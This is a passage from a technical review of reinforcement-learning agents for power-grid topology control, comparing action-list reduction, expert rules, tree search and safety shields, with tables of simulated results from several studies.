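| 14 substations | 209 | 64 | 1,679 | 2,017 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 512 | 1,391 | 1,774 |
| 118 substations | 73,357 | 512 | 113 | 435 |

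On the 14-substation grid, the agent with the prior matched a greedy agent and decided about six times as fast. On the 36-substation grid, it earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward and decided about 200 times as fast. The 512 candidates are only 0.8% of the actions on this grid, about the same share as in Lehna and colleagues' fixed list of 508. But the program selects the candidates again in each hazardous state, so an action left out when it is useless can be included later when it is needed.

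The 118-substation test was much harder because an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once. The prior nearly quadrupled the survival time, but LJN, a specialised agent based on the winner of the 2023 competition, survived longer, at 718 steps, though it took about 2.5 times as long to make decisions. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap in survival to limiting their own agent to one action per step when the grid's rules allow several. They also think the network that predicts the loadings could be improved. If it wrongly predicts a high loading for the action that would save the grid, that action may not be among the candidates.

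### When the guidance applies only in training

Engineers may want to use expert rules to train an agent and then remove them. Van der Sar and colleagues found that this can worsen the results. The next table compares agents that kept a rule after training, agents that lost it and agents that never had it. For the activation threshold, agents that lost the rule had their threshold lowered from 0.99 to 0.8 after training, and agents that never had it used 0.8 throughout.

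| Rule | Measure | Kept | Lost after training | Never had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line reconnection | Time steps survived, with opponent | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Return to reference topology below 0.9 | Episodes completed, no opponent | 87.8% | 34.0% | 78.6% |
| Activation threshold of 0.99 | Episodes completed, no opponent | 92.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% |

In all three cases, agents that lost the rule did worse than agents that never had it, probably because a rule also changes which states the agent encounters in training. If substations return to their reference topology whenever the grid is calm, the agent usually starts from a familiar topology when the next overload occurs. Without the rule, its earlier splits accumulate into topologies it has rarely seen. Agents that lose an action mask after training can fail for a similar reason.

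Adding a rule after training is less risky. Agents trained without the line reconnection rule survived 5.5% of the time steps when they received it later, almost as many as agents that had it from the start. Raising the activation threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 after training increased the share of completed episodes from 78.6% to 91.6%.

Physics-guided exploration is meant to end with training, and the trained agents in those tests did well without further exploration. But the filter applies only to exploratory steps, so in operation a trained agent can still choose a removal that the filter would have rejected, unless a shield checks its actions.

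An agent can keep using guidance in operation only if the control room can calculate it. An activation threshold is easy to calculate because it needs only the current line loadings. The cap on continuous actions in the 2022 baseline was harder. During training, the simulator reduced any action that was too large. The finished agent could not alter the simulator, so Serré and colleagues had to replace this correction with an approximate limit, which they tuned by hand.

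## Do restricted agents learn faster and run the grid better?

Shortening the list of actions speeds up simulating every candidate and can also speed up training, but it does not reliably help an agent keep the grid running. On the small test grid, the effect depended on the training settings and on whether an opponent was disconnecting lines.

### Four lists on the same grid

Van der Sar and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on the simulated 14-substation grid. They gave the same kinds of agent four lists of bus-splitting actions. The longest contains all 178 usable actions, which the N-0 rule cuts to 133 and the N-1 rule to 73. The shortest contains only the nine actions that an earlier team picked by hand.

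For each list, they trained five PPO agents from different random starting points, each for 100,000 decisions. They also ran a greedy agent, which needs no training. These are the results without an opponent:

| Actions | Greedy: time steps survived | Greedy: time per decision | PPO: time steps survived | PPO: episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 488 ms | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 133 | 100% | 370 ms | 87.3% | 78.6% |
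| 73 | 99.7% | 210 ms | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 32 ms | 56.2% | 27.0% |

A greedy agent tries every action on its list, so its results indicate whether the list contains the actions needed to keep the grid running. It still completed every episode with 133 actions, and it completed 98% with 73. The N-1 rule had therefore removed very few needed actions, at least while no lines were under attack. But the share of time the PPO agents survived was over nine percentage points lower with 73 actions than with 133. Most of that loss probably comes from how they learned, because the needed actions were still on the list.

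With nine actions, both kinds of agent did badly, so this list probably lacks necessary remedies. PPO outlasted the greedy agent only with this list, possibly because PPO can learn to prepare for later steps, which matters more when few of the available actions solve a problem outright. The team that devised the list reported that its own agent did much better, surviving 82% of the time steps. That agent used a form of Q-learning and observed different features of the grid, so a list that works well for one agent may not suit another.

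Almost all of the reduction in decision time came from the greedy agent, which was 15 times as fast with nine actions as with 178. The PPO agents took between 2 and 5 milliseconds per decision with every list, because they don't simulate the candidate actions.

The shorter action lists also did not speed up learning here. During training without an opponent, the agents with 73 actions never outperformed those with 133 or 178, and the agents with nine did worst.

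### When the training settings change

Van der Sar and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with two settings changed. The agents went over each batch of experience 15 times instead of five, and they received a small bonus for varying their choice of actions. The grid, the lists and the amount of training stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of time steps survived.

| Actions | Original settings | Changed settings |
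|---|---|---|
| 178 | 85.7% | 95.1% |
| 133 | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| 73 | 77.9% | 94.0% |
| 9 | 56.2% | 47.4% |

The list of 133 actions fell from first place to third. The agents with 73 actions gained 16 percentage points, more than the largest gap between the three longer lists under either set of settings. Someone who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that the N-1 rule harms learning, or, after only the second, that the N-0 rule does. One can safely conclude only that nine actions were too few on this grid without an opponent, and the order of the other three lists remains uncertain.

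Van der Sar and colleagues conclude that engineers need to retune an agent whenever they change how many actions it has. The need to retune also weakens other comparisons in the field, because teams usually tune their own design more carefully than the baseline.

A long list of actions might affect off-policy methods such as Q-learning differently from PPO, because they can reuse older experience and PPO cannot. *On the Impact of Action-Space Dimensionality in Interconnection Power Flow Control* (Alsharif, Valko and Veith, 2026) examines how the number of actions affects off-policy agents.

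These results are also hard to extend to larger grids. In 100,000 decisions, an agent can try each of 178 actions about 560 times, but each of the 66,810 actions on the 36-substation grid only once or twice. Shortening the list of actions should help much more on that grid, but van der Sar and colleagues did not test this and warn that full experiments with such long lists may not be feasible.

### With an opponent, nine actions did best

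When an opponent disconnected lines, however, no agent completed an episode, so the table shows only the percentage of time steps survived. A baseline that took no actions survived 1.9% of time steps.

| Actions | Greedy | PPO trained without opponent | PPO trained with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 9.6% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 9.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 9.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

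The list of nine actions came first in all three columns, which makes a fluke less likely, but the margins are small. Among the agents trained with an opponent, the gap between nine actions and 178 is less than five hours in a simulated four-week episode. The agents with nine actions also spent more time with an overloaded line, 1.1% compared with 0.7%.

Van der Sar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the experts' choice of robust actions. This is plausible because the team that drew up the list started from the N-1 rule. Another possible explanation is that a short list gives an agent fewer ways to make things worse on a damaged grid, since the activation-threshold experiment showed that unnecessary splits can do harm. A comparison with nine randomly drawn actions would have been useful. If those had done equally well, the length of the list would explain the advantage, rather than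 the experts' choices.

The test may also be too hard for it to distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. Van der Sar and colleagues note that another group found this grid almost impossible to operate after the loss of certain lines, and left those lines out of its own experiments. If the opponent disconnects one of them early, the choice of action list hardly matters.

The best evidence that a short list of actions saves training time comes from a longer experiment with the opponent. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the settings that had worked best individually, including an activation threshold of 0.99, and trained agents for 500,000 decisions. Agents with nine actions survived 8.6% of the time steps and those with 133 survived 8.4%, but training with 133 took twice as long. An operator might still prefer the agents with 133 actions, because lines were overloaded for only about half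 as much of the time under their control. Neither version matched the greedy agents.

### What the competition rankings can show

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions tested agents on larger grids, where designers have far more reason to restrict the agent's actions. The table lists some of the placings that van der Sar and colleagues record. "Simulated" means the agent tried candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one.

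| Competition | Place | Candidate actions | Learned? | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020, 36 substations | 1 | 66,674 | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS 2020, 36 substations | 1 | 732 | Yes | Yes |
| 2021, 36 substations | 2 | 208 | Only to raise alarms | Yes |
| 2021, 36 substations | 3 | All bus splits | Yes | Yes |
| 2022, 118 substations | 1 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2022, 118 substations | 2 | 314 | No | Yes |
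| 2022, 118 substations | 3 | 1,000 drawn at random | No | Yes |
| 2023, 118 substations | 1 | 1,516 | Yes | Yes |

SMAAC, the winner in spring 2020, kept nearly every action, so a short list of actions was not essential even on a grid with more than 66,000 of them.

The Austrian company enliteAI placed third in 2021 and first in 2022. In 2021 it kept all the actions to avoid losing any that might prove useful, and in 2022 it cut the list to 2,000. The cut may not explain the better result, because much else changed between the two competitions. The grid grew from 36 to 118 substations, the team added a program for redispatch, the scoring no longer rewarded timely alarms, and the rivals were different.

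The 2022 runners-up used an agent with no learning. It simulated 314 bus splits and used an optimisation program to adjust power stations. They had also tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results with it.

The third-placed agent that year did not split any substations. Whenever the grid was in danger, it simulated 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch and took the one that lowered the highest line loading most. The grid has only 178 lines that can be switched without cutting off part of it, so an even draw of 1,000 would try each of them five or six times. A random draw of 1,000 bus splits would cover little more than 1% of the 72,957 available, and nobody has shown that this would work as well, so the agent's result does not prove that expert selection is unnecessary.

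Rankings compare whole systems, and the teams rarely tested one part at a time. Marchesini and colleagues complain that most entries used very small action spaces of their own design, often with little evidence for the choice. Still, the table shows a suggestive pattern: agents placed highly with or without learning and with long or short action lists, but every agent listed after spring 2020 simulated candidate actions before acting.

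### How much comes from selection, simulation or learning?

A partial answer comes from enliteAI's own experiments. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, describe the winning agent and test several versions of it. AlphaZero is the Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. On a grid, the search starts from the current state and builds a tree. Each branch is an action, and each node is the state to which the action leads. At every node, the program follows the action with the highest value of

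Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, P(a) is the probability that the neural network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it from this node, and N is the total for all actions there. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. The search has tried action A 49 times, with an average result of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.3, so A scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/50 = 0.56. It has never tried action B, whose probability is 0.1, so B scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the search tries it next. But if an untrained network spreads its probabilities evenly over 2,000 actions, B's probability is 0.0005 and its score is 0.005, so the search will keep returning to A. Dorfer and colleagues count 72,958 topology actions on this grid, and spreading the probabilities over all of them would lower an untried action's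 score even further.

A list of 2,000 actions allows 4 million sequences of two actions, compared with more than 5 billion for the full list. Dorfer and colleagues judged that training on the full list would take an unreasonable amount of computing power, so they kept only the 2,000 actions that a greedy search chose most often.

The researchers then compared several agents on the simulated 118-substation grid, using 52 test weeks with ten random seeds each. An opponent disconnected lines at random times.

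| Agent | Time steps survived | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Takes the network's first choice | 50.4% | 13 ms |
| Simulates all 2,000 actions, without learning | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Simulates the network's top 25 | 65.3% | 34 ms |
| Searches the tree with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Network's top five, with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 53 ms |

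Simulation made a larger difference than learning. Checking the network's top 25 actions in the simulator, instead of taking its first choice, added almost 15 percentage points. Learning added only about four points over simulating every action, but it cut computing time by more than three quarters. Lehna and colleagues also found that training made decisions faster on the 36-substation grid without significantly raising the score.

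The four-point gap is still interesting because the agent that simulates 25 actions survives longer than the one that simulates all 2,000, even though both choose the action with the best immediate result. Dorfer and colleagues conclude that the network had learned which actions work well over several steps. The tree search did better still, but it had access to the true future of each episode, so its 76.9% is closer to an upper limit than to what an operator could expect.

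An agent using only redispatch and curtailment outperformed every bus-splitting agent except the one with knowledge of the future, but it had to shift or curtail an average of 988 MW per step. Adding bus splitting reduced this average to 396 MW and improved survival. The agent that won the competition also used redispatch, so its win is weaker evidence for the value of its 2,000 bus splits than it might seem.

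All of the bus-splitting agents used the same list of actions, so these results don't show how much the selection contributed. Measuring that would require running the same agents with 2,000 randomly chosen actions.

### Does a tree search need a short list?

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, varied the list of allowed actions for an AlphaZero-type agent on a simulated grid with 14 substations. They tested lists of 203, 142 and 82 actions, each including the option to do nothing. The first list leaves out only duplicates, and the other two follow the N-0 and N-1 rules. The agents with the longest list learned fastest and most steadily over four training runs.

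Zetto and colleagues suggest that the stricter rules remove unusual arrangements that an agent needs in extreme situations. That may be part of the reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the results of van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent, which completed 98% of its episodes under the N-1 rule. A simpler explanation is that a tree search can cope with 203 actions, so cutting the list brings too little benefit to offset even a small loss. Zetto and colleagues expect larger grids to need stricter cuts.

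They also compared their agent with others that learned without a tree search:

| Agent | Time steps survived |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO with redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO with topology actions | 40.3% |
| PPO trained first by imitation, with a reduced action set | 51.2% |
| PPO with van der Sar and colleagues' best settings and rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
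| Tree search, reward of 1 for each step survived | 98.4% |

(These figures are not comparable with the survey's, even though both grids have 14 substations. Doing nothing achieved 20.9% there.)

With the original reward, the tree search was barely better than the best PPO agent, but it needed about 40 million training steps, while the PPO agent needed about 100,000. Simplifying the reward produced a larger gain. When the agent no longer had to weigh line loadings and disconnections, it survived longer and learned more steadily.

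Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" for this task, and that a reliable agent also needs a few rules based on knowledge of the grid. The increase from 40.3% to 91.8% between the two PPO agents is consistent with this, but they differ in their rewards, software and training settings as well as their rules.

Stronger support comes from removing the learned guidance from the tree search. Without a network to identify promising actions, the agents reached an average peak of 7,220 steps out of 8,064 within 25 million training steps. With the original guidance, they reached 7,250 but needed considerably more training. A version that also learned to estimate the value of each state was so slow that it completed only 20 to 30 million training steps in 72 hours. On this grid, the search accounted for most of the performance. The network was more useful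 on the 118-substation grid, where it let Dorfer and colleagues' agent simulate 25 actions instead of 2,000.

### An attempt to do without expert knowledge

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, by contrast, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) neither reduce the agent's action set nor set an activation threshold, because they want it to discover good strategies by itself. The agent can act even on a quiet grid to lower the power lost in the lines, and it does not simulate candidate actions.

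The only restriction is an action mask. At each step, the agent makes a separate choice for every element of the grid. A generator can stay as it is, move to either busbar or disconnect, which makes four options. A consumer has three, because disconnecting it would end the episode. A line has six, because each of its two ends can go on either busbar. If an element is under maintenance or in cooldown, the mask leaves only the option to do nothing.

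This design avoids the long list. On the 118-substation grid, with 186 lines, 62 generators and 91 consumers, the network would need 186 × 6 + 62 × 4 + 91 × 3 = 1,637 outputs (leaving out the batteries), compared with almost 73,000 for a list of all the bus splits. But the agent has to be able to combine these choices freely, so Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues lifted the usual limit of one substation and one line per step.

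They trained PPO agents on a simulated grid with just five substations, using 18 episodes for training and two more for testing. They then measured how much training an agent needed before it could complete an episode and go on completing it in every later test. For the two test episodes, agents that had trained with an opponent needed an average of about 110,000 and 120,000 steps. Agents that had trained without one needed 1.45 and 1.6 million. (These figures are for the agents that observed the grid as a graph of its elements.)

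Harder training therefore seems to have produced stable behaviour sooner. But the averages exaggerate the difference. The researchers counted a run that never became stable as 6 million steps, and the spread of the results is roughly what you would expect if one of the five runs without an opponent never did. The other four would then have needed roughly 300,000 to 500,000 steps, still several times as many as with an opponent.

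Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues conclude that agents can perform well with very little expert knowledge, and their results support this for a grid with five substations. The results don't show whether the mask helped, because they compared their agents only with one that does nothing, which completed three of the 20 episodes. They didn't test an agent without the mask or one with a list chosen by experts.

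The disagreement between Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues and Zetto and colleagues is therefore limited. The two groups used different grids and different rules, and neither tested the other's design. They agree on the length of the action list, since both got good results after removing only duplicate or impossible actions. They differ over whether an agent also needs to simulate actions and follow rules about when to intervene. Settling that would require running the agent of Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues on a larger grid, under the usual limit of one substation per step.

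### Fewer actions or better ones?

Marchesini and colleagues built the RL2Grid benchmark to make such comparisons easier. It defines 39 standard tasks on seven simulated grids, and 32 of the tasks use topology actions. Tasks at higher difficulty levels have more actions. On the 14-substation grid, the easier level has 50 and the harder one 209.

The researchers ran simulations for 72 hours to choose the actions for each level. They sampled actions at random and ranked them by survival rate, the share of steps in which an action did not cause the grid to collapse. The easiest level uses the highest-ranked actions.

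An agent on an easier level therefore has fewer actions and, on average, better ones. If it learns faster, either difference could be the reason. Comparing the top 50 actions with 50 chosen at random would separate the two effects. Survival rate is also an imperfect measure of an action's usefulness, because an action that changes almost nothing will rarely make the grid collapse. It could therefore rank above one that resolves serious overloads but is dangerous at the wrong moment.

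RL2Grid also offers two optional rules drawn from operators' experience, an activation threshold and a return to the original topology. Marchesini and colleagues report that these rules greatly improved the performance of every learning algorithm they tested and let agents learn from less training experience. This fits the survey's finding that agents did better with a high activation threshold. The evidence for restricting when an agent acts is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of actions, because the benefit appeared with several algorithms and on more than one grid.

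### A masked agent with wider responsibilities

Most of these experiments measure an agent's performance by how long it keeps the lines within their limits. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) also required their agent to prepare for the loss of any single line and to improve the grid's damping, which determines how quickly oscillations die away after a disturbance.

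The simulated grid has nine connection points (buses), three generators and three consumers. At each step, the agent can switch a line, change a generator's output by up to 50 MW, adjust a generator's voltage or do nothing. An action mask prevents it from opening a line that is already open or setting a generator beyond its limits. The researchers trained five PPO agents with the full reward and five with a reward that ignored damping. They then tested all ten on 500 new episodes of 20 steps, along with a policy that acts only when a line is overloaded or would be if another line were lost.

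The agents with the full reward had average returns of 56.6 to 58.9, compared with 51.2 to 53.0 for those trained without the damping reward and −7.2 for the simple policy. They also kept the lines within their limits almost all the time. Judging from the penalties that Papadopoulos and colleagues report, even the worst of the trained agents had about one overload in 500 episodes. The agents left the grid exposed to at most about 21 further overloads after the loss of a line.

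These are good results on a very small grid, and they are evidence for the reward. They don't show whether the agents would have learned more slowly or performed worse without the mask, because all ten trained agents used the same one. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose masking partly to avoid adding penalties for impossible actions to an already complicated reward.

The training record shows that masking impossible actions gives little protection, because agents can still choose a possible action that brings down the simulated grid. Early in training, agents often reached states for which the simulator could not calculate the power flows. Each time, the episode ended with a penalty of 10,000. Average returns in this phase were between −5,000 and −7,000, which suggests that at least half of the episodes ended this way. In 50,000 test steps, however, the agents with the full reward never reached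 such a state.

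## What safety does a restriction guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Papadopoulos and colleagues' test results are good evidence of how their agents behave, but they don't guarantee safety in states the tests did not reach. A guarantee has to cover those states too, and it should hold even if the agent has learned a poor policy. The argument for such a guarantee is short, but making its assumptions true for a power grid is much harder.

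### A proof that does not depend on the agent

A state is acceptable if it meets every safety requirement, for example if no line exceeds its limit. Engineers call a set C of acceptable states control-invariant if, in every state in C, at least one available action is certain to keep the system in C, whatever disturbance occurs. Given such a set, the restriction permits only the actions that are certain to keep the system in C.

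If the system starts in C, it never leaves. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by induction:

1. At step 0, the system is in C by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in C at step t. Then at least one action is permitted. The agent can take only permitted actions, and all of them lead to states in C, so the system is in C at step t + 1.
3. The system is therefore in C at every step, and every state in C is acceptable.

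The proof's only assumption about the agent is that it picks a permitted action. The proof holds even if the agent is untrained or chooses at random, so it covers training as well as operation. It also applies to masking, replacement and projection, provided that only permitted actions reach the system.

### When every step looks safe

Checking that each action leads to an acceptable state is not enough to guarantee safety. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW supplies a town that also has a small power station, and the line carries whatever demand the station does not meet. Demand is 100 MW now, will rise to 110, 120 and 130 MW over the next three steps, and will then stay at 130 MW. The station can change its output by at most 5 MW per step. Its power is expensive, so the agent tends to keep its output low. A shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if the line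 would carry more than 100 MW.

| Step | Demand (MW) | Station output (MW) | Line flow (MW) | Output needed to stay safe later (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| 1 | 110 | 15 | 95 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 130 | 25 | 105 | 30 |

At step 1, the agent cuts the station's output to 15 MW. The line carries 95 MW, so the shield allows the cut. At step 2, only the largest possible increase passes the check. At step 3, even the largest increase leaves the line overloaded, so no permitted action remains.

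The last column is calculated backwards from step 3, when the station must produce at least 30 MW. Its output can rise by only 5 MW per step, so it must produce at least 25 MW at step 2, 20 MW at step 1 and 15 MW at step 0. The states that meet these minimums form a control-invariant set. A shield that checked whether the next state belonged to this set would have blocked the cut at step 1, when the line still had 5 MW to spare.

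If the set is too hard to calculate for the whole system, the shield can instead check a plan several steps ahead. Krasowski and colleagues describe a shield that approves an action only if the action begins a plan that stays within the limits and ends in a smaller set already known to be control-invariant. If the shield cannot find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one.

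### What has to be true

The proof assumes a correct model. If the station can really change its output by only 3 MW per step, then even if the agent raises the output as fast as it can, the station reaches only 29 MW at step 3 and the line carries 101 MW. The model may be simpler than the real system, but Krasowski and colleagues require its predictions to include everything the real system might do. It would be safe to assume 3 MW when the truth is 5 MW, but not the reverse. Experiments on simulated grids often meet this assumption automatically, because the shield predicts with the same simulator that is used in place of the grid.

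Disturbances must also have a known limit. If demand may exceed the forecast by up to 3 MW, the station must produce 18 MW at step 0 instead of 15, and its 20 MW are still enough. If the excess may reach 6 MW, the station needs 21 MW, so the system starts outside the set. The more disturbances the engineers want to cover, the fewer states they can call safe. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a safety filter, another name for a shield, keeps acting when conditions go beyond those it was designed for, but without any guarantee.

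On a grid, the most difficult disturbance is the sudden loss of a line. The N-1 criterion can limit which disturbances a safety guarantee must cover, since it does not include the loss of two elements at once. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers of autonomous cars often use a similarly weakened requirement, which does not count a collision against the car if other drivers made it inevitable. A grid operator could likewise exclude double line failures from its safety requirement, but customers would still lose power.

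The shield also needs reliable information about the system's state. If the meter shows 20 MW at step 1 but the station is producing only 18 MW, the station can reach no more than 28 MW by step 3. The shield can allow for an error with a known limit, for example by requiring a reading of at least 22 MW if the meter may be wrong by up to 2 MW. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs verified sensing.

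Finally, every state in the set must have at least one permitted action. A control-invariant set meets this condition by definition, but only for the actions engineers used to calculate it. If they later limit the agent to increases of at most 3 MW, this has the same effect as a slower station. A cooldown can also leave a state with no permitted action, by making the one helpful substation unavailable. Engineers therefore have to calculate the set for the actions the agent will have.

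Calculating this set is the main obstacle on a large grid. One of the most general methods, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, works backwards from the unsafe states, much as in the table. Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, and on the 36-substation test grid the line flows alone account for 59. Other methods scale better but can represent only certain shapes of set. Krasowski and colleagues' literature search found 47 works with hard guarantees. The six that concerned power systems all used simulators.

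### How much each method proves

Few grid agents come with a proof of this kind. The methods that engineers use instead support weaker statements:

| Method | What it establishes | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield based on a control-invariant set | The system never leaves acceptable states | The four assumptions above |
| Control barrier function | The same | The same, and a valid function |
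| Simulation one step ahead | The next state is acceptable | An accurate simulation |
| Learned model of an action's effects | The next state is probably acceptable | Data that cover the state in question |
| Penalty or limit on expected cost | Violations are rare on average | Successful training and similar conditions in operation |
| Reduced action set chosen for effectiveness | Nothing about safety by itself | Not applicable |

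A control barrier function is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield permits an action only if h does not fall too quickly, for example only if

next h ≥ (1 − κ) × current h

with κ between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can then never become negative. The obvious candidate in the town example is the line's spare capacity, 100 MW minus the flow. With κ = 0.5, the agent may use up half of it at each step, so the flow may rise from 80 to 90 and then to 95 MW. At step 3, the rule demands a flow of at most 97.5 MW, but the station can then produce only 30 MW, which leaves 100 MW on the line. No action satisfies the rule, so spare capacity is not a valid barrier function here. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a valid one is not trivial.

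Some proofs of invariance do depend on the agent. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the agent's action to that of a fixed controller built from a simple physical model. They measure how close a state s is to danger by V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix chosen in advance, and count the state as safe if V is at most 1. Their design ensures that

next V ≤ α × current V − r

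where r is one part of the agent's reward and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If the current V is at most 1 and r is at least α − 1, the next V is at most α + (1 − α) = 1, so the system stays in the safe set. But nothing forces r to stay above α − 1 at every step. Whether it does depends on what the agent has learned, so this theorem gives less protection against a badly trained agent than a shield does.

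Penalties and cost limits give assurance only about averages. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, considers a limit on expected total cost suitable where occasional breaches are tolerable, such as for the thermal loading of equipment and battery wear. For voltage levels, Jin suggests a stricter limit on the expected cost at every step. Individual breaches remain possible because this still limits only an expected value.

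Another option is to prove safety properties of the trained neural network itself. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, do not do this while training grid agents because the proofs take too much computation to repeat and someone has to write every safety property by hand. Instead, they record states in which the agent acted unsafely and restart some training episodes from those states. On a simulated grid with six substations, the retrained agents exceeded 95% of line capacity less often and received more reward, but this method does not rule out violations.

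### Putting useless and dangerous actions on one list

In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) propose a shield that needs no model of the system. They build on earlier work that calls an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best achievable result. They add unsafe actions to this category, and the shield blocks both kinds, which is meant to make the agent safe and speed up its training.

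The user has to list the forbidden actions for each kind of state. Politowicz and colleagues argue that the shield is correct because it blocks everything on the list, but this makes the agent safe only if the list contains every unsafe action. They also assume that an unsafe action immediately earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. But delayed harm is common on power grids. In the town example, the cut to 15 MW causes an overload two steps later, so it neither earns the lowest reward immediately nor ends the episode.

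A reduced action set does not guarantee safety either, though it is not presented as a guarantee. Any of Binbinchen's 208 actions may overload a line in some grid states. A smaller set can still make a shield more practical, because the shield has fewer actions to simulate.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

If the four assumptions hold, every mechanism that enforces the permitted actions is equally safe, so engineers can choose among them by how well the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They calculated one control-invariant set for each task and used it for all three mechanisms. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, ten times each.

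None of the restricted agents left the safe set, even during training. The unrestricted agents left it on the quadrotor task, and some kept leaving it after their performance had levelled off. The restricted agents also earned more reward at the start and learned about as fast or faster. These results agree with the proof but do not test its assumptions, because the simulated disturbances came from the bounded range the calculation allowed for.

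On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists. Small rounding errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. Projection also tends to put the system at the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are permitted at the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row the agent had hardly any actions left to choose from.

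The mask did less well on the quadrotor partly because it could represent the permitted actions only as a box centred in the action space, which can leave out many safe actions. The later masks by Stolz and colleagues allow other shapes and compared more favourably with random replacement. The best replacement action may also depend on the application. In a simulated energy management system described in Krasowski and colleagues' survey, a fixed safe fallback worked better than a random safe action.

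### A shielded agent on a simulated grid

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that measures the risk, a fallback policy, and a rule that decides when the fallback takes over. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, applies this kind of filter to grids in Grid2Op. A neural network proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. The monitor simulates the proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if the highest line loading would exceed a threshold.

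Malik describes the fallback in two ways. In the main description, the threshold is typically 1.0, and the shield searches a small prepared list for the safe action that differs least from the proposal. In the implementation notes, the threshold is 0.98, and the shield does nothing instead. Doing nothing may itself be unsafe on a grid that has just lost a line.

Malik trained all the agents on the 14-substation grid and none on the large grid, which has 59 lines. The flat agents choose low-level actions directly, and the hierarchical agents choose among broader topology goals. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated operation.

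| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Flat, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
| 14 substations, normal | Flat, shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| 14 substations, normal | Random actions, shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| 14 substations, line outage | Flat, no shield | 50.4 | 1.21 | None |
| 14 substations, line outage | Flat, shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
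| 14 substations, line outage | Hierarchical, shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large unseen grid | Flat, no shield | 200.0 | 0.88 | None |
| Large unseen grid | Safety-only controller | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large unseen grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | None |
| Large unseen grid | Hierarchical, shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the flat agent survived three times as long with the shield as without it. But the results contradict Malik's claim that safety is a "runtime invariant" that does not depend on the quality of the policy. With the shield, the flat agent's peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above either threshold. The agent that chose at random was also shielded, and it lost the grid about halfway through the average episode. A shield that met all four assumptions would have protected the grid for all 200 steps. The shield probably failed partly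 because it looks only one step ahead, as in the town example, and Malik calls longer predictions an important next step.

The shield intervened only once in every four episodes, so the hierarchical agent's success after an outage is weak evidence about the shield. The choice of actions must have accounted for most of that success. Malik did not report how the hierarchical agent performed in this test without the shield, so the contribution of each part remains unknown.

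The test on the large grid was too easy to separate the agents, since all of them survived to the end, even the flat agent without a shield. That agent's peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. The hierarchical agent ran closer to the limit without the shield, with a peak loading of 0.98 compared with 0.87 with it. Malik also tried the full system on another unseen grid, where it survived 190 steps on average, but gave no results for the other agents there. The experiments suggest that the system can transfer to new grids, but they do not show that it transfers better than an ordinary agent.

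### Correcting the cooling of a data centre

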